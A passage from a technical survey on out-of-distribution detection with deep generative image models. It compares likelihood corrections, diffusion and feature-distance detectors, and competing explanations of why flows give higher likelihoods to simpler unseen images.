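Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore score several statistics together. Their method, DoSE, computes the log-likelihood, the latent density and the volume term for every training image. It then estimates how often each value occurs and adds up the logarithms of these frequencies for a new image:

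DoSE(x) = Σ_j log q_j(T_j(x))

T_j is a statistic and q_j is its estimated density on the training data. A low total means the image's statistics are unusually high or low. The sum treats the statistics as independent. A second version avoids this assumption by fitting a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data, to all the statistics jointly.

The joint version reached 0.955 against SVHN. It reached 0.949 with CelebA as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, where the two sets of likelihoods overlap. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a typicality test that flags unusually high or low likelihoods. That test reached 0.634 on the same pair.

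DoSE assumes that OOD images are unusual in at least one of the chosen statistics, and that these statistics behave the same on training images and new ID images. Morningstar and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, both VAEs and Glow severely memorized their training data, which would break the second assumption.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images at many noise levels. Its likelihood is also unreliable for out-of-distribution detection. In a comparison in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), a bound on this likelihood detects SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.091. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) traces the problem to the low noise levels, where image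 complexity strongly affects the bound, and proposes another complexity-corrected likelihood ratio.

Most early diffusion detectors used reconstruction error instead. They damage an image, let the diffusion model restore it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained only on ID images should restore those well and make OOD images look more like its training data. This assumption can fail, because a model can also learn to restore images in general. Xiao and colleagues found that VAEs reconstruct OOD images surprisingly well.

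DDPM-OOD (2023) adds noise to an image and then removes the noise, while LMD (2023) hides parts of the image and fills them in (inpainting). Barkley and colleagues list 0.390 for DDPM-OOD and 0.992 for LMD against SVHN, but LMD reaches only 0.557 against CelebA. LMD also needs about 10,000 passes through the network per image.

DiffPath (2024) uses a single pretrained diffusion model for many detection tasks instead of training a new one for each ID dataset. It measures how quickly the diffusion path from an image towards pure noise changes and how much it bends. The method assumes that these measurements differ between datasets even when the model was trained on neither. It takes 10 passes through the model and reaches 0.910 against SVHN.

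SCOPED (2025) reduces the cost further by examining the log-density near one point. A diffusion model estimates the score function s(x) = ∇ log p(x), the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. SCOPED compares its squared length with the curvature:

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x), where κ(x) = −Tr(∇s(x))

The numerator and denominator have the same average over the model's own distribution. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(x) = −x and κ(x) = d, so T(x) = ‖x‖²/d. Ordinary samples lie about √d from the centre, so their T is near 1. T is 0 at the centre, where the density is highest, and 0.25 halfway between the centre and an ordinary sample. SCOPED can therefore flag a point for having an unusually high density.

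Real images do not follow a Gaussian, so their T need not equal 1. SCOPED learns the usual range of T from ID data and flags images that fall outside it, which assumes that T is fairly consistent across ID images. It needs two passes and two derivative calculations, and reaches 0.814 against SVHN. According to Barkley and colleagues, both DiffPath and SCOPED required tuning for each dataset, which is difficult without OOD examples.

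### Adding noise and testing the latent space

A 2026 proposal changes the image before the flow scores it. It builds on an identity for the average log-likelihoods of ID data P and OOD data Q under a model P_θ:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The left side should be positive, but it can be negative if the OOD data have much lower entropy than the ID data. Adding Gaussian noise to the OOD images raises H(Q). In Kim's experiments with Glow, noise with a standard deviation above about 0.01 brought the AUROC for SVHN close to 1.

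A real detector cannot add noise only to OOD images, because it has not yet identified them. The method, called SPEM, therefore compares each image with stored ID images in the feature space of a pretrained network. It then adds noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where λ is the highest cosine similarity found and α sets the overall strength. An image with λ = 0.6 receives eight times as much noise as one with λ = 0.95. The flow then scores the noisy image, and a low likelihood marks it as OOD.

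Kim reports that SPEM restored the expected likelihood order on ten pairs of datasets. A variant that gives the flow only the noise, not the image, performed about as well. In that variant, the flow gets information about the image only through the strength of the noise, which is a function of λ. The flow therefore adds little beyond converting a similarity in feature space into a likelihood, and SPEM's success is better evidence that the pretrained features are useful than that the flow is.

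Another approach tests whether the latent vectors follow the Gaussian that the flow assumes. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed why a single likelihood value is not enough. When they doubled the contrast of SVHN images, the likelihoods coincided with those of CIFAR-10, so no threshold, even a two-sided one, could separate the two datasets. They also rescaled the latent vectors of OOD images to the distance from the centre typical of a Gaussian. The flow decoded these vectors into images much like the originals, so distance from the centre is not a reliable test either.

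They instead fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the latent vectors of a group of inputs and compute its divergence from the standard Gaussian:

KL = ½ (Tr Σ + μᵀμ − d − log det Σ)

This measure is zero only if the latent values have zero mean, have unit variance and are uncorrelated, so it can detect correlations that do not change the average length of the vectors. The method's AUROC was close to 1 on almost all the problems tested, but it scored groups of inputs, and all the inputs in a group must come from the same source. To score a single image, the method splits the image's latent vector into several parts and treats them as the group. This version beat the baseline, but it assumes that the parts behave like separate samples.

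### The corrections compared

The comparison by Barkley and colleagues brings many of these methods together. The figures below are AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Method | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Diffusion likelihood bound | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.928 | 0.532 |
| DDPM-OOD (reconstruction) | 0.390 | 0.659 | 0.536 |
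| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 |
| Improved CD (energy-based model) | 0.910 | – | 0.830 |
| DoSE | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.571 |
| MSMA (score function at several noise levels) | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.615 |
| LMD (inpainting) | 0.992 | 0.557 | 0.604 |

The AUROCs against SVHN range from 0.064 to 0.992, while all but one of those against CIFAR-100 lie between 0.477 and 0.615. Morningstar and colleagues report results for both DoSE and the plain likelihood of the same Glow models. DoSE raises the AUROC from 0.064 to 0.955 against SVHN, but only from 0.520 to 0.571 against CIFAR-100. Correcting for smoothness or contrast removes a large error on SVHN's house numbers, but it adds no information about which objects a photograph shows.

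CIFAR-100 is hard to detect when CIFAR-10 is the ID data because the two datasets contain similar images. But when CelebA is the ID data, DiffPath detects CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.998 and DoSE with 0.956.

The exception is Improved CD, an energy-based model from 2021, which scores 0.830. An energy-based model gives each image an energy E(x), with p(x) proportional to exp(−E(x)), and does not have to compute the normalizing constant. Xiao and colleagues mention earlier evidence that these models are less affected by the likelihood reversal, although the models' ID and OOD likelihoods still overlap considerably. A generative model can therefore do much better than chance on this pair, but a single result does not establish why.

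### Why the likelihood ratio scores 0.931 in one paper and 0.064 in another

Barkley and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.064 for the likelihood ratio on SVHN and credit the method to its original paper, which reported 0.931. Their figure matches a later reimplementation by Morningstar and colleagues, which used Glow instead of PixelCNN++ and fixed μ at 0.15 instead of tuning it. The difference is too large to be chance variation, since the original result had a standard error of 0.032 over ten runs.

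The value of μ is also unlikely to be the cause, because Ren and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments. The reimplemented ratio and the plain Glow likelihood have identical AUROCs to three decimals against SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-100, so subtracting the background score evidently left the ranking of the images almost unchanged. The background Glow may have given all the images similar scores, or the implementation may have contained an error. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the ratio may suit autoregressive models better, since these assign a separate probability to every pixel value.

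The 0.064 is therefore a result for one Glow implementation and does not refute the original experiment. But it shows that the formula alone is not enough to make the method work, and the 0.265 on a VAE supports the same conclusion.

WAIC has a more serious problem, because its published results conflict. Choi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.00 against SVHN with five Glow models, while Morningstar and colleagues got 0.143 with the same number. Ren and colleagues got 0.146 with PixelCNN++. A change of model family can't explain the gap between the two Glow results, although the models differed in size and training. Choi and colleagues had suggested that SVHN likelihoods might be very sensitive to starting weights and architectural settings, which fits how little the models need to disagree to reverse the score.

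These differences carry over into comparison tables. The table in Serrà and colleagues gives WAIC 1.000 and the likelihood ratio 0.912 against SVHN, both copied from the original papers, whereas the 2026 table gives 0.143 and 0.064. The two tables therefore support opposite conclusions about whether either method is worth using. To compare the formulas fairly, researchers would need to run every score on the same trained models, and also run each one on the kind of model it was designed for.

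## 2019 to 2026: competing explanations of the likelihood failure

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher density than its training photographs, yet the images it generates never look like house numbers. Any explanation has to account for both facts, and those proposed since 2019 differ most over whether a perfect model of the training data would rank the images in the same wrong order. If it would, detectors need a score other than the likelihood; otherwise, better models could be enough.

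### The typical set

In high dimensions, the region of highest density can hold almost no probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, but nearly all of its samples lie at a distance of 53 to 58 from the origin, near a sphere of radius √3072 ≈ 55.

This happens because probability is density times volume, and there is far more volume further out. Halfway from the center to the sphere, the density is about 2¹⁶⁶² times as high as on the sphere, but a thin shell there has 2³⁰⁷¹ times less volume than an equally thin shell at the sphere. The inner shell therefore holds about 2¹⁴⁰⁹ times less probability.

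The typical set is the region that holds nearly all the probability. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a detector should check whether an input lies in the model's typical set. An image x belongs to it if its negative log-likelihood is close to the average value, which is the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius √d. When d = 3,072, the origin lies outside the shell because its negative log-likelihood is 1,536 nats below average. If such a Gaussian were centred on a uniform grey image, that image would have the highest density, but samples would look like static.

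The typicality test applies the same condition to a batch of M inputs and flags the batch if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H| > ε

Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H by averaging over the training images, which worked better than averaging over images generated by the model. They set ε by drawing many batches of M images from held-out ID data and choosing the value that 99% of these batches stayed below. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged.

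| Glow trained on | Batches drawn from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test did much worse on near OOD data. With the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than CelebA test images did, so no threshold could have worked.

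These results are weak evidence that typical sets explain the failure. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average likelihood did about as well, flagging 44% of pairs of SVHN images and every larger SVHN batch. A more direct test of the geometry, which checks whether latent vectors lie near radius √d, flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images and no MNIST batches.

### Estimation error outside the support

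Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation because it implies that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images gives house numbers a positive density.

If the supports of the ID and OOD data overlap, no detector can separate single images perfectly, and an inaccurate model can outperform a perfect one. In an experiment demonstrating the second point, a pretrained Glow served as the true distribution, and another Glow was trained on 40,000 of its samples. The newly trained Glow fitted those samples worse than the original (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected CelebA better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

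They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence is all heads, but it is not typical, because typical sequences contain about 75% heads. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its probability, so size and probability alone are no reason to reject the all-heads sequence.

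Their own explanation is that the supports do not overlap, so even infinitely many draws from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. They acknowledge that nobody can test this. If it is true, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and the high scores that real models give them must come from estimation error.

A model could assign foreign images a higher likelihood than genuine ones even if its total error were very small. Suppose the true distribution consists of a million equally likely images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each genuine one has a slightly lower probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Yet only about 1% of the model's samples are foreign, and its average negative log-likelihood on genuine images rises by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83.

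The failure requires a smaller error when there are fewer foreign images. With 100 of them, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think real datasets may differ in size in this way, because far more pixel combinations produce a textured image than a smooth one.

They also explain why the typicality test can work. If a model tends to give foreign images too much density, an unusually high likelihood suggests that an image is foreign, whatever the true distribution looks like. The test's successes therefore fit both explanations.

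### Entropy

The average log-likelihood of a dataset depends on how varied the data are as well as on how well the model fits them. To see this, start from the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data distribution q and the model p:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log p(x)]

The first term on the right is −H(q), the negative entropy of the data. Rearranging gives

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

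Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply this identity to both the training distribution p\* and the OOD distribution q. The OOD data score higher on average exactly when

H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

If the model is perfect, the last term is zero and the condition becomes H(p\*) − H(q) > KL(q‖p\*). An OOD dataset then scores higher on average than the training distribution if its entropy is lower by more than its KL divergence from that distribution.

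In the one-dimensional example from the second-order analysis, the foreign Gaussian has a variance of 0.25. Its entropy is lower by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and the divergence is 0.318 nats. Subtracting the divergence from the entropy reduction gives the same advantage of 0.375 nats.

In the 2018 Glow results, the model trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 7,340 bits to encode an average SVHN house-number image. This figure is the entropy of SVHN plus the divergence of the model from the SVHN distribution. A Glow trained on SVHN needs about 6,320 bits, so the entropy can be no higher than that. The divergence must be at least roughly 1,020 bits, and the CIFAR-10 model therefore fits SVHN badly. It still assigns SVHN images higher likelihoods on average than CIFAR-10 images, because it needs about 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 image.

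The identity concerns averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem extend it to individual images using Chebyshev's inequality. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of a random OOD score minus a random ID score. If μ is positive, at least a share 1 − σ²/μ² of such pairs are in the wrong order. If μ is four times σ, that share is at least 15/16, and the AUROC is at most 1/16.

The identity also suggests why likelihood ratios can help. If r is a background model or a compressor, the average ratio on OOD data is

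E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

The entropy of the OOD data cancels, but the correction works reliably only if r does not fit the OOD data much worse than it fits the ID data. The typicality test uses the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data, so it can miss OOD data whose lower entropy offsets a poor fit.

Entropy is very hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem could not measure how much each term contributes. Kim's experiment, which added noise to SVHN images, also worked with CelebA as the ID data, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy because noise can also worsen the model's fit to the images.

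Disjoint supports would also change the conclusion about perfect models, because KL(q‖p\*) would be infinite and a perfect model would never score the OOD data higher than in-distribution data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem, because real models do not give OOD images infinitely low scores.

### Local pixel patterns

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the coupling layers of flows, which use some of the pixels to shift and scale the others. Larger scales increase the volume term, but they also push the latent values away from zero, which lowers the latent density. A layer can avoid lowering the density if its shift first cancels most of each pixel's value. The likelihood is therefore high when the layer can use the unchanged pixels to predict the ones it transforms.

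Coupling layers often split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, which usually have similar colours. A RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST could use these neighbours to predict the hidden pixels of MNIST digits, although its training data contained no digits. Its scale factors were largest in plain backgrounds and other uniform patches, which helps explain why smooth images receive such high likelihoods.

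Hiding the top or bottom half of the image instead did not solve the problem. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the next two layers reproduced their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made such copying harder by adding a narrow bottleneck to the networks that compute the shifts and scales. In the model trained on FashionMNIST, this lowered the likelihood of MNIST below that of the training data, which did not fall. In the model trained on CelebA, it narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood.

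In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured how much of Glow's ranking such local patterns can explain. They compared each pixel with the average of its immediate neighbours and scored an image by how common these differences were. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. The correlation was above 0.95 for small Glow models limited to 8 × 8 patches.

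Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures, ranked images by likelihood almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair. House numbers therefore rank above photographs whichever dataset the model was trained on, which explains why detection works in only one direction.

In another experiment, they used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, to separate an image's content from its texture. They combined the strengths of the waves in one image with the positions of the waves in another. The mixed image mostly resembled the one that supplied the positions, but its likelihood correlated strongly with that of the image that supplied the strengths (above 0.8) and hardly at all with that of the image it resembled (below 0.05).

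The type of network also matters. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. But the new model was a worse density model of FashionMNIST, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built an autoregressive model that could use only pixels within three rows or columns of the one it was predicting. They trained this model and a full PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and compared the two.

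| Images scored | Full model, bits per dimension | Local model, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Information from distant pixels improves the score for CIFAR-10 by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image, but does not improve it for SVHN. This difference could help identify SVHN images as out-of-distribution. However, the full model scores SVHN better than CIFAR-10 by 0.99 bits per dimension, or about 3,000 bits per image, which hides the difference.

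Discounting what natural images have in common can improve likelihood-based detection. Schirrmeister and colleagues did this with a likelihood ratio, using a Glow trained on Tiny Images as the background model. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROC rose from 0.088 to 0.939 against SVHN, but only from 0.517 to 0.668 against CIFAR-100. Shared local patterns therefore explain much of the far-OOD failure, but removing them still leaves near-OOD data hard to detect.

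### A single Gaussian for clustered data

Flows usually map images to a single Gaussian, although the images may fall into separate clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi argue that this mismatch creates areas of misplaced density. A flow is continuous and invertible, so it can stretch the Gaussian into two lobes but cannot fully separate them, and some density must remain in between.

They demonstrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. A flow with a single Gaussian as its latent distribution assigned an average log-likelihood of −3.25 to the training data and −4.87 to foreign points between the clusters. When they used a latent distribution with two separate peaks, the log-likelihood of the foreign points fell to −40.11.

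The same change helped with images of trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST. When Kamoi and Kobayashi assigned each class to its own peak before training, Glow's average negative log-likelihood for MNIST rose from 1,372 to 2,680. But the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because Glow models trained on only one of the two classes, which has much less need for separate peaks, still gave MNIST relatively high likelihoods (average negative log-likelihoods of 1,595 and 1,792). The method also had only a limited effect on Glow when they trained on two clusters of CIFAR-10 images and tested on SVHN.

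### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density is a meaningful measure of how unusual an input is. The same image can be stored in different ways without losing information, and the choice should not affect whether it counts as an outlier. But it does affect the density. If an invertible function f converts x to z, the change-of-variables formula gives

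p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

A standard Gaussian variable x has density 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = −3, about 90 times lower, so a density threshold can separate the two points. Replacing x with u = Φ(x), the probability that a standard Gaussian value is at most x, removes this difference. The derivative of Φ is the Gaussian density, so the change-of-variables formula divides that density by itself. The density of u is therefore 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and a density threshold can no longer distinguish the two points.

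A further change of coordinates can reverse the order. The map v = u² is also invertible between 0 and 1, and v has density 1/(2u). The density is 1 at x = 0, where u = 0.5, and 370 at x = −3, where u = 0.00135. The probability of a value below −3 is still 0.00135, but judged by density, −3 now looks far more normal than the centre of the original Gaussian.

Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, if a density is positive throughout a convex region, a suitable change of coordinates can give every point almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test has the same weakness, because in the uniform coordinates above every point has the average log-density and therefore counts as typical.

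They also construct a failure using ordinary pixel colours. Almost all the pixels in their example are shades of black, spread over a colour range with a volume of about 1,000. About one pixel in a thousand is white, but the white pixels occupy a volume of only 1. Black and white therefore have the same density, although white pixels look like obvious outliers.

A likelihood ratio does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant. But choosing the background distribution still means guessing what outliers look like.

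Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that a change of coordinates cannot move a point into the support of the data, so if house numbers have a true density of zero, they have zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, because any Gaussian noise on the images would make the supports overlap.

Their result shows that density does not guarantee out-of-distribution detection, but it does not explain why trained models consistently assign higher likelihoods to smooth images. It also does not apply directly to discrete models such as PixelCNN, which assign probabilities to images and show the same failure.

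### Thin regions and intrinsic dimension

A region can have a very high density but contain little probability if it is thin enough. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main Gaussian represents the ID data and has standard deviations (σ, σ, ε), where ε is tiny, so it resembles a flat sheet. The other represents OOD data and has standard deviations (ε, σ, ε), so it resembles a thread. The model assigns the thread a small share δ of the total probability.

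A Gaussian's peak density is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations. The thread's peak is therefore about δσ/ε times as high as the sheet's. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, it is 100 times as high, even though only one in a million of the model's samples comes from the thread.

Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point without leaving the region where the data concentrate. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. For images, it is usually far below the number of pixel values, because most random changes to the pixels do not produce another natural image.

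Kamkari and colleagues measure the intrinsic dimension that the trained model assigns to the area around an image. For diffusion models, they describe an estimator based on the score function, which points straight back towards a thin surface from any point close to it. The estimator adds a little noise to the image many times, collects the directions given by the score function and counts how many are independent. Subtracting this count from the number of pixel values gives the intrinsic dimension.

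Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension are high enough. An image of a house number may pass the likelihood check but should fail the dimension check. They report that the method matches or beats the best earlier detectors built on the same generative models.

The geometry also explains why the failure mainly affects simple OOD data. If a model gave high density to a region with more dimensions than the ID data, that region would hold a lot of probability, and the model would generate images from it. A region with fewer dimensions can have high density but hold so little probability that the model never generates images from it.

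### Why tabular data rarely show the failure

If high dimension and strong local correlations cause the failure, it should be rare in tabular data, which usually has fewer features and weaker correlations. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested this prediction in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, using all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained NICE, a simple flow, on half of the normal data in each dataset and compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors.

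The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next best method. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Eight other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so the dataset may be difficult. For every method, the researchers chose the settings with the best average AUROC across the datasets, which a user without labelled anomalies could not do.

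Kim and colleagues count a result as counterintuitive only if most other detectors beat the flow and the smallest of their leads exceeds a set margin. No dataset met this definition, but it is lenient, because a single detector with a tiny lead over the flow is enough to stop a result from counting. The raw results are more convincing, because the largest lead any detector had over the flow on any dataset was 0.166.

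They give two reasons for the difference from images. The first is the number of dimensions. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If OOD data have a likelihood advantage in each dimension, the total advantage grows with the number of dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to smaller sets of roughly independent components and trained a flow on them. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, which is still worse than chance.

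The second reason is correlation between features, which they measured by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of features. A low ratio indicates strong correlation. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but 0.39 to 0.81 for four of the tabular datasets. Of the 28 datasets on which the flow did not finish in the top two, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. This figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the other 19 datasets.

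The entropy identity suggests another possible reason. The failure requires OOD data with sufficiently low entropy, which anomalies in tables may be less likely to have.

### Which explanations fit together

Several of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. Local pixel patterns explain why a model gives high density to smooth images it has never seen, and low intrinsic dimension explains how it can do so without generating them. Both explanations are also compatible with estimation error, because a preference for local patterns is one way a model can misestimate density outside the support of its training data. Kamkari and colleagues present their account as complementary to those of Kirichenko and Schirrmeister.

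The entropy identity is compatible with all of these explanations, but it leaves part of the failure unexplained. A dataset's entropy is the same whichever model scores it, so differences between models must come from the divergence terms. Replacing Glow's convolutional networks with fully connected ones reversed the usual likelihood order of FashionMNIST and MNIST without changing either dataset, so MNIST's simplicity does not make the failure inevitable.

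The main disagreement is over whether a model that matched the true data distribution perfectly could still fail at out-of-distribution detection. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, as well as Le Lan and Dinh, argue that it could, whereas Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that it would not on pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The answer depends on whether the supports of the two distributions overlap, which cannot be determined from any finite collection of images. Nalisnick and colleagues applied the typical-set explanation to the trained model, which is compatible with blaming estimation error for the failure. The two explanations conflict when the typical-set argument is applied to the true data distribution.

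For existing models, the evidence favors estimation error. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows learned to separate them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with PixelCNN++ without reducing the likelihood of the ID data. These models can therefore represent a density that ranks both datasets correctly, but ordinary training does not produce it. Both experiments used the OOD images during training, which a label-free detector cannot do.

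## 2018 to 2020: feature distance and self-supervised training come together

While some researchers tried to correct the likelihood score, others developed detectors that measure distance between features. In 2018 the features usually came from a classifier trained on labelled images. By 2020 they could come from self-supervised training, which creates a training task from unlabelled images.

### Distance to the nearest class

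Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, added a detector to a finished classifier without retraining it. They took each training image's feature vector z from the layer before the output and computed the mean μ_c of every class c. They also computed a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, using each vector's deviation from its own class mean. The outlier score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

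S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

As Salehi and colleagues note, the idea comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian. If the classes are equally common and share a covariance, the probability of class c is proportional to exp(−½ · squared distance to μ_c). Expanding the squared distance gives

zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it does not affect the class probabilities. The rest is linear in z, as is a neural classifier's output layer. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that a trained classifier's features may be roughly Gaussian within each class. This does not strictly follow, because the same output layer also works with features that are not Gaussian. But they found that assigning test images to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

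The cancelled term matters for detection. Suppose two classes have means (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and Σ is the identity matrix. A feature vector at (2, 10) has squared distances of 116 and 100 from the two means, so the second class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.9997. The second class gets the same probability at its own mean, where the squared distances are 16 and 0. But the distance score is 100 at (2, 10) and 0 at the mean.

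Lee and colleagues extended this score in two ways. They changed every pixel of the test image by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance, which separated ID and OOD images better in their experiments. They also measured the distance at several layers of the network and took a weighted sum. The table shows the effect on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN.

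| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest class probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Distance at the last feature layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Distance after changing the pixels | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Distance at several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Distance with both additions | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The basic distance needs labels to train the classifier and compute the class means, but it needs no OOD examples. The additions do need OOD examples in this experiment, because Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset under test.

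They also tried tuning on adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to mislead the classifier. This requires no out-of-distribution data, but the AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.991 to 0.955 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 0.984 to 0.844 for a CIFAR-100 classifier. For CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over the basic distance therefore depended on tuning on examples of the images to be detected.

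### Predicting how an image was transformed

When a program rotates an image, the angle can serve as a label, so no human labelling is needed. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) used such labels to train a detector. It combined two options for flipping, nine for shifting and four for rotating into 72 transformations, and trained a network to identify which one had produced each image.

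To score a new image x, they apply all 72 transformations and check how well the network identifies them. The simplest version averages the probabilities it gives to the correct answers:

n(x) = (1/72) · Σ_j p(j | T_j(x))

T_j(x) is the image after transformation j, and a low n(x) marks the image as OOD. The method assumes that recognising the transformation requires features specific to the ID images. For instance, a network trained on horses can recognise a rotation from the position of the legs, but this doesn't help with a photograph of a ship.

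The main version of the method also accounts for transformations that the network confuses even on ID images. For each transformation, it fits a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of probabilities) to the network's outputs on the training images. It scores a new image by adding up the log-densities of its 72 outputs under these distributions. The simple average does only slightly worse.

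Golan and El-Yaniv trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and used the other nine as OOD data. The average AUROC over the ten classes was 0.860, compared with 0.648 for the best earlier method they tested. On photographs of cats and dogs, their method averaged 0.888 and no competitor exceeded 0.525. These tests are not fully label-free, because someone has to select the images of a single class. The method also did worse when the ID class contained more varied images, with an AUROC of 0.580 for CIFAR-100's group of non-insect invertebrates.

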